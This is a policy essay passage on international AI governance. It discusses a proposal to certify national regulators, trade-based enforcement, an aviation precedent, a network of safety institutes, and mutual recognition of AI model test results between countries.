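*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes avoiding much of the model-by-model work by having states set up an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions. The organization would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. National regulators would still deal with companies. A country could accept a model from Japan, for instance, because inspectors had found that Japanese regulation met the standards.

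Countries would enforce the standards through trade. Each would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The organisation might require such laws as a condition of certification. A country that was lenient towards an offender would then risk losing its own certificate, so governments would need to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

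The paper, two of whose authors worked at Microsoft, gives several reasons why states might join. Countries with leading developers could keep company secrets from international inspectors, and poorer ones could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf. The paper acknowledges that states might still use inspections to obtain technology, or use the organisation for political ends, and it recommends including both groups of countries on the organisation's board. It also suggests that a small group could start and admit others later.

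Aviation offers some evidence that this could work. The FAA rates other countries' aviation regulators, and airlines from a country with a failing grade can't add flights to the United States. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014. Because Indian airlines wanted American passengers, the Indian government hired more inspectors, and the country got its rating back the following year.

But in that case the United States was the inspector. Under the AI proposal, it would be the most important country to inspect, and it has no federal law that requires developers to submit models for testing. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, its members would have to block American AI, including products made elsewhere that contained it. Few members could do without those products, so they would more likely lower the standard until the United States passed.

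The import ban would also be hard to apply because customs officers can't tell which AI model helped write the software in a car. And a good regulator can still approve a dangerous product. The FAA had one of the best reputations in the world when it certified the 737 MAX.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a more direct system, in which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause their development. This would depend less on the quality of each country's regulator, but the American and Chinese governments would have to let a foreign institute stop their companies' work, and neither has shown any sign of accepting that.

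### What could count first

Of the four degrees of acceptance, belief is the easiest to extend now, at least for tests of open-weight models, which institutes can run without anyone's permission. Three or four institutes could run the same tasks on the same copy of a model, repeat them enough times that agreement is unlikely to be chance, and publish where their results differ. Better test methods won't give institutes access to unreleased closed models, which depends on companies and the US government.

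Countries could then rely on an institute for the particular tests on which its results had repeatedly matched those of the others. Kenya might accept a Singaporean test of fraud by AI agents, as Ethiopia accepts firewall certificates, and use its own staff to check the results in Kiswahili. Subjects like fraud would be a sensible place to start, because testers can show each other nearly everything. Safeguard tests would be harder, and tests that use classified knowledge about weapons would probably stay among close allies.

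Legal recognition will take longest. The World Internet Conference report also puts it after joint testing. A first agreement could require only that regulators admit a foreign test report as evidence and give reasons if they repeat the test. The test report would expire when the developer changed the model or its safeguards, or after perhaps six months, whichever came first.
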